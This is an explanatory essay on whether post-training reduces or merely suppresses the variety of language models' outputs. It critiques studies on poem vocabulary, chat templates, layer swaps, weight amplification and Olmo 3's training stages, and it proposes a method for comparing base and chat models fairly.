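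The models repeated a few words across many poems. "Light" appeared in more than 40% of each model's poems, and "quiet" in 66% of those by GPT-OSS 20B. But each model rhymed between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs of words, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. The most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning they can produce diverse poems but avoid doing so.

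The first half of that claim is sound for words and rhymes, because a rhyme that appeared in the poems isn't lost. It's harder to extend the claim to ideas. Two models opened a requested haiku about incarceration with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". Replacing stone with steel adds a word to the count without adding an idea. Some of the rarest words are mistakes, such as "dimened", or "unrelentless", which appears in 20 of the Qwen models' poems.

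The prompts also supplied much of the variety. A poem about prison needs different words from a poem about gardening, so 248 topics would produce a large vocabulary even if a model wrote only one poem per topic. Matthews and Hamilton say that the variety appears without any change to the prompt to encourage it, but changing the topic does encourage it. The million poems include only about 19 from each model for each combination of form and topic. An idea that a model would use in one of every 1,000 haiku about incarceration would therefore have had only about a 2% chance of appearing in that model's sample.

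Matthews and Hamilton also looked at 1,442 published human poems, in which the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up only 12% of the rhymes. They warn that this collection is small and unbalanced. Size also affects the result, because a larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words. Word frequencies often roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Under that law, increasing the vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 words raises the top 1%'s share of the text from 53% to 62%, even though the writing is no lazier.

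All 16 models had been through post-training. Without their base models, we can't tell whether post-training made the rare rhymes rare or whether they were rare already.

### Removing the chat format

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a template, markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave chat models the instruction without the template. The weights (the numbers learned in training) stayed the same, so any new answers had to come from the chat models themselves.

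Across five small chat models and nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For six of the tasks, including stories, variety was measured by embedding distance. For the other three, which asked for news, travel recommendations and book recommendations, GPT-4o extracted the topic, destination or title from each of 1,024 answers.

These last three are more useful here, since two different titles are different answers however the model words them. Yun and colleagues define their score as a fraction of the maximum entropy, but many of the published values are above 1, so they appear to be plain entropies. If they use natural logarithms, Llama 3 8B's book recommendations went from the equivalent of 4.4 equally common titles to 56, while its news topics went only from 1.06 to 1.15. Invented books may have raised the figure for books, but a gain that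 large would be hard to explain by mistakes alone. It suggests that the template was suppressing many titles.

Yun and colleagues also tried encouraging creativity in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model while keeping the template. The last three rows below show their entropies converted into effective numbers.

| | Template | Template and request for creativity | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from Reddit prompts, embedding distance | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
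| News topics | 1.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Travel destinations | 8.2 | 33 | 23 |
| Book titles | 8.6 | 2.6 | 25 |

The diversity prompt worked well for travel, hardly changed the stories, and made the book recommendations much less varied. Perhaps asking for creativity led to the same few "creative" books in most conversations.

For a model that Yun and colleagues trained themselves, removing the template lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 39% to 24% and success at following precise instructions from 31% to 16%. Some of the extra distance between stories may therefore come from the model not following the request.

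Varied output doesn't have to be low in quality, though. The same model trained on the same examples without any template scored 44% and 31% on those tests, and its stories had an embedding distance of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the model trained and used with the template. But both this model and the first model, when given the bare instruction, produced less varied book recommendations than with the template. The template's effect evidently depends on the model and the task.

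Yun and colleagues don't report how varied the base models' answers were, so we don't know how much of the original variety came back. Most people also can't use this method, because a chatbot's software adds the template automatically.

### Putting the base model's layers back

The layer swap in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* changes the model instead of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried putting back every run of consecutive layers from the base model, and tested each swap by asking for random digits or letters within a given range. They kept the run that gave the most even spread over the valid answers, provided that validity stayed above 90% of the chat model's level. They replaced 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

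They then asked 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a national park in the United States", 128 times each. The share of possible correct answers that appeared at least once rose by 170% on average, while the proportion of replies that were correct fell by only 1.8%. For poems, stories and jokes, embedding distance rose by 43% and an AI judge's quality scores fell by 2%.

Post-training seems to have reduced variety more through some layers than through others. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network had little effect. Averaging the base and chat models' weights throughout the network raised the embedding distance of the creative writing by only 27% and lowered its quality by 6%.

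But the restored layers are copies of the base model's, so the swap could bring back answers even if the chat model had lost them. The experiment shows where variety was reduced, and that the remaining chat layers can still use what the restored layers provide.

We also can't conclude that the answers were gone. Zhang and colleagues used min-p sampling for every model, which could have hidden rare answers that the chat model still had. The swap might only have raised those answers above the cutoff. The comparison also didn't include the base model, so the size of the gain doesn't show how much of the base model's variety returned.

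### Amplifying the chat model's own weights

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, avoid the problem of the backup copy because they use only the chat model's own weights. They run the model on prompts that call for creativity, such as "Surprise me", and on prompts that don't, such as "Be precise". For each set, they calculate how important each weight is:

$$S_{ij}=\sum|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert$$

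Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight, $x_j$ is the signal it multiplies, and the sum covers every token of every prompt in the set. The method selects the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others, and multiplies them by $1+\alpha$. It uses no further training or example answers, so it can't add new facts or plots to the model.

The experiments covered six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first task asked for variety directly, by requesting ten words as different in meaning as possible. In the unaltered models, the ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all words given, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. Amplifying the selected weights lowered that share by 10 percentage points and raised the entropy by 0.59, which means the effective number of different words rose by about 80%.

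Longer answers changed less. The average embedding similarity between a model's answers fell by 2.4% for unusual uses of an object and by 5.5% for game-show challenges. In ratings by 720 people, both kinds of answer became more original, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but the uses became less useful. One of the top-rated answers was to hollow out a book's pages and glue in strips of wood to make a giant marimba. Each rating was for a single answer, so the ratings would be just as high if a model suggested the marimba every time. The models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about 3 percentage points.

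Schapiro and colleagues picked the settings that worked best for each model on the word task, so the gain on that task is probably somewhat inflated. The gain is still better evidence of suppression than the layer swap. The number training by Baldelli and colleagues provides similar evidence, since the trained models named more cities even though the training examples contained none. In both cases, the information needed for the new answers must have survived post-training, even if no prompt could have brought those answers out. Neither study checked whether the base model used to give the same answers.

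### Following one model through training

Researchers can find out what post-training changes by comparing versions of the same model from before and after each stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

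Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate real differences of view from noise. They had models play 150 different people and asked each "person" twice which colour they associated with a word such as "chalk". If one person's two answers differ as much as answers from two different people, the simulated population may just be giving random variations on a single view. Among real people, answers from two different people differ more than one person's two answers. In a second task, the models judged similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

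No model was as diverse as people, and models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training. But only the Llama 2 pair compared a base model with a chat model. In the other four pairs, the counterpart had already been trained on example answers, so the study mostly concerns the later part of post-training.

Karouzos and colleagues cover the whole training process for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The reasoning version, Think, and the ordinary chat version, Instruct, went through the same kinds of training with different data. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's distance.

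| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 | – |
| Training on preferences | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | – |
| Remaining at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think's example answers came from only two models, while Instruct's came from several sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this explains why Think lost more variety at the first stage. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less accurate.

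Instruct's developers started from Think rather than from the base model. They took Think as it was after its first stage, when it had 38% of the base model's variety, and trained it on about 2.2 million more examples, which raised the figure to 62%. This increase doesn't show whether the variety was still in Think but suppressed, or whether Instruct learned it from the new examples.

#### More words, fewer meanings

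Between the base model and the finished Think model, the stories' embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but a measure of how many different words and phrases they used rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's low score for words may be partly due to it repeating itself in loops, since Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6 and the recommended setting for the base model is 1. Stories that wander off the subject also increase embedding distance, though few users would miss them, and an AI judge preferred the finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

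For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues removed the incorrect answers and measured how much of the decline in variety remained among the correct ones. The share was 83% for following precise instructions and 57% to 64% for maths, but only 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another, where almost all of the lost variety had come from errors. Stories can't be checked this way, and the loss of variety matters more for them.

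#### Is it "in the weights"?

Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. They report that variety didn't recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse in variety is in the models' weights and that inference-time changes alone can't fix it.

Their figures for summaries contradict the first claim. Without reasoning, the finished model's embedding distance on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. However, the quality of the news summaries dropped sharply, so this may not be variety that anyone wants.

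The second conclusion is also too broad. Removing the reasoning is only one possible change, and they didn't test requests for variety or lists. A base model and its chat model differ in their weights, so any difference in their default answers to the same prompt must come from the weights, whether the chat model gives an idea a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

### Can fewer problems be solved after training?

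Loss seems easier to test in mathematics, because a problem that a model can't solve in any number of attempts is out of its reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that base models overtake models trained with checkable rewards when both get many attempts. This suggests that the training makes a model more reliable on some problems but less able to solve others.

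An example shows how the lead can change hands. Suppose there are two problems:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average share solved with one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average share solved within 300 attempts | 97.5% | 51.5% |

The trained model would have a 95% chance of solving problem B within 30,000 attempts, so failing in the first 300 wouldn't mean it had lost the ability to solve it. Curves like these show that a solution has become rarer, but they can't distinguish a very low probability from zero.

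The base model's score may also be too high. If the checker looks only at the final answer, some of the hundreds of attempts could be marked correct because of a lucky guess or a faulty argument. Checking the reasoning would lower the score, perhaps by enough to remove the base model's lead.

Easy problems don't help settle the dispute. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all the Olmo models that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved 94% to 97% within 16 attempts, even though the base model got only 56% right per attempt and Think got 93%. Of the two finished models, Think solved more problems on the first attempt in a 164-problem programming test (87.7% compared with 81.2%), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98.2% compared with 95.7%), a difference of about four problems.

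Reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, either. When Hu and colleagues rewarded rare strategies more, their model did better than before training, averaged over limits of up to 64 attempts per problem.

### What a prompt's failure or success can show

A model can still be capable of variety that a diversity prompt fails to produce. Asking the small Llama model for creativity raised the embedding distance between its stories only from 0.33 to 0.34, but the same weights produced a distance of 0.48 once Yun and colleagues removed the template. The book recommendations are an even clearer case, because the diversity prompt reduced the effective number of titles to 2.6, while the bare instruction raised it to 25.

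A prompt's apparent success can also mislead if variety is measured poorly. Post-training made Olmo's stories much more varied in their words but more alike in meaning. A prompt with the same effect would look very successful to anyone who measured only the variety of words.

Even a correct count of ideas can't establish that the *base model's* variety has returned. Suppose the base model tells four jokes equally often, about a scarecrow, a bicycle, a skeleton and a tomato. With a diversity prompt, the chat model also tells four equally often, about a scarecrow, some atoms, a snail and a ghost. Both have an effective number of four, so a comparison of totals would give a recovery of 100%. But only one of the base model's four jokes came back:

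$$\text{recovery}=\frac{|I_{\text{base}}\cap I_{\text{chat}}|}{|I_{\text{base}}|}=\frac{1}{4}$$

where $I_{\text{base}}$ and $I_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of ideas in the two models' answers. The 66.8% recovery reported for verbalized sampling has the same problem.

A user who just wants a new joke will be satisfied with the snail and ghost jokes, wherever they came from. Their appearance proves that the chat model can produce them, but it doesn't show whether the skeleton joke was lost or suppressed.

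### A fair comparison with the base model

To measure how many of a base model's ideas remain after chat training, researchers would need the base model and a chat model made from it, preferably with the versions in between, as with Olmo 3. They would also need to make the two models' answers comparable in several ways.

Choosing the prompts is the hardest part. A base model may continue "Write a story" as if it were the start of a web page about writing exercises. To get a story instead, researchers could put a few example requests and answers before the real request, and give the chat model the same text. The examples should be of other kinds of request so that they don't supply ideas for the story. Researchers should also try several sets of examples, because a base model's answers depend heavily on the opening text. Finally, they should test the chat model with its normal template, with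 and without diversity prompts, because that is how people use it.

Next, the researchers would have to remove the bad answers. People who don't know which model wrote each story could mark it as acceptable or not. The researchers would then compare equal numbers of acceptable stories, much as Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct solutions. They should also report the number of attempts. If only 30% of the base model's stories are acceptable, it takes about 3,300 attempts to get 1,000 acceptable ones, and a user might reasonably prefer the chat model's narrower but more reliable output.

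The comparison needs to control for length because a longer story has room for more events, which gives it more ways to differ from other stories and more chances to share something with them. The simplest solution is to ask for stories of about 150 words and compare only those close to that length. Cutting longer stories short would remove their endings, where the plots often differ.

The same people should then group all the stories by plot, using a rule fixed in advance and still without knowing which model wrote each story. If a language model does most of the sorting, people should check a sample from each source, because the sorting model might group polished stories more accurately than rough ones.

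The sampling settings matter too. A temperature of 1 with no cutoff would sample from the models' actual probabilities, while top-p and min-p can exclude the rare ideas the researchers are looking for.

Suppose a plot makes up 1% of the base model's acceptable stories. If it never appears in 3,000 acceptable stories from the chat model, its share of those stories is very likely below 0.1%, which would mean post-training has made it at least ten times rarer for that prompt. But a few absences are weak evidence when many plots are checked. If 100 plots each made up exactly 0.1% of the chat model's acceptable stories, about five would be missing from the 3,000 by chance.
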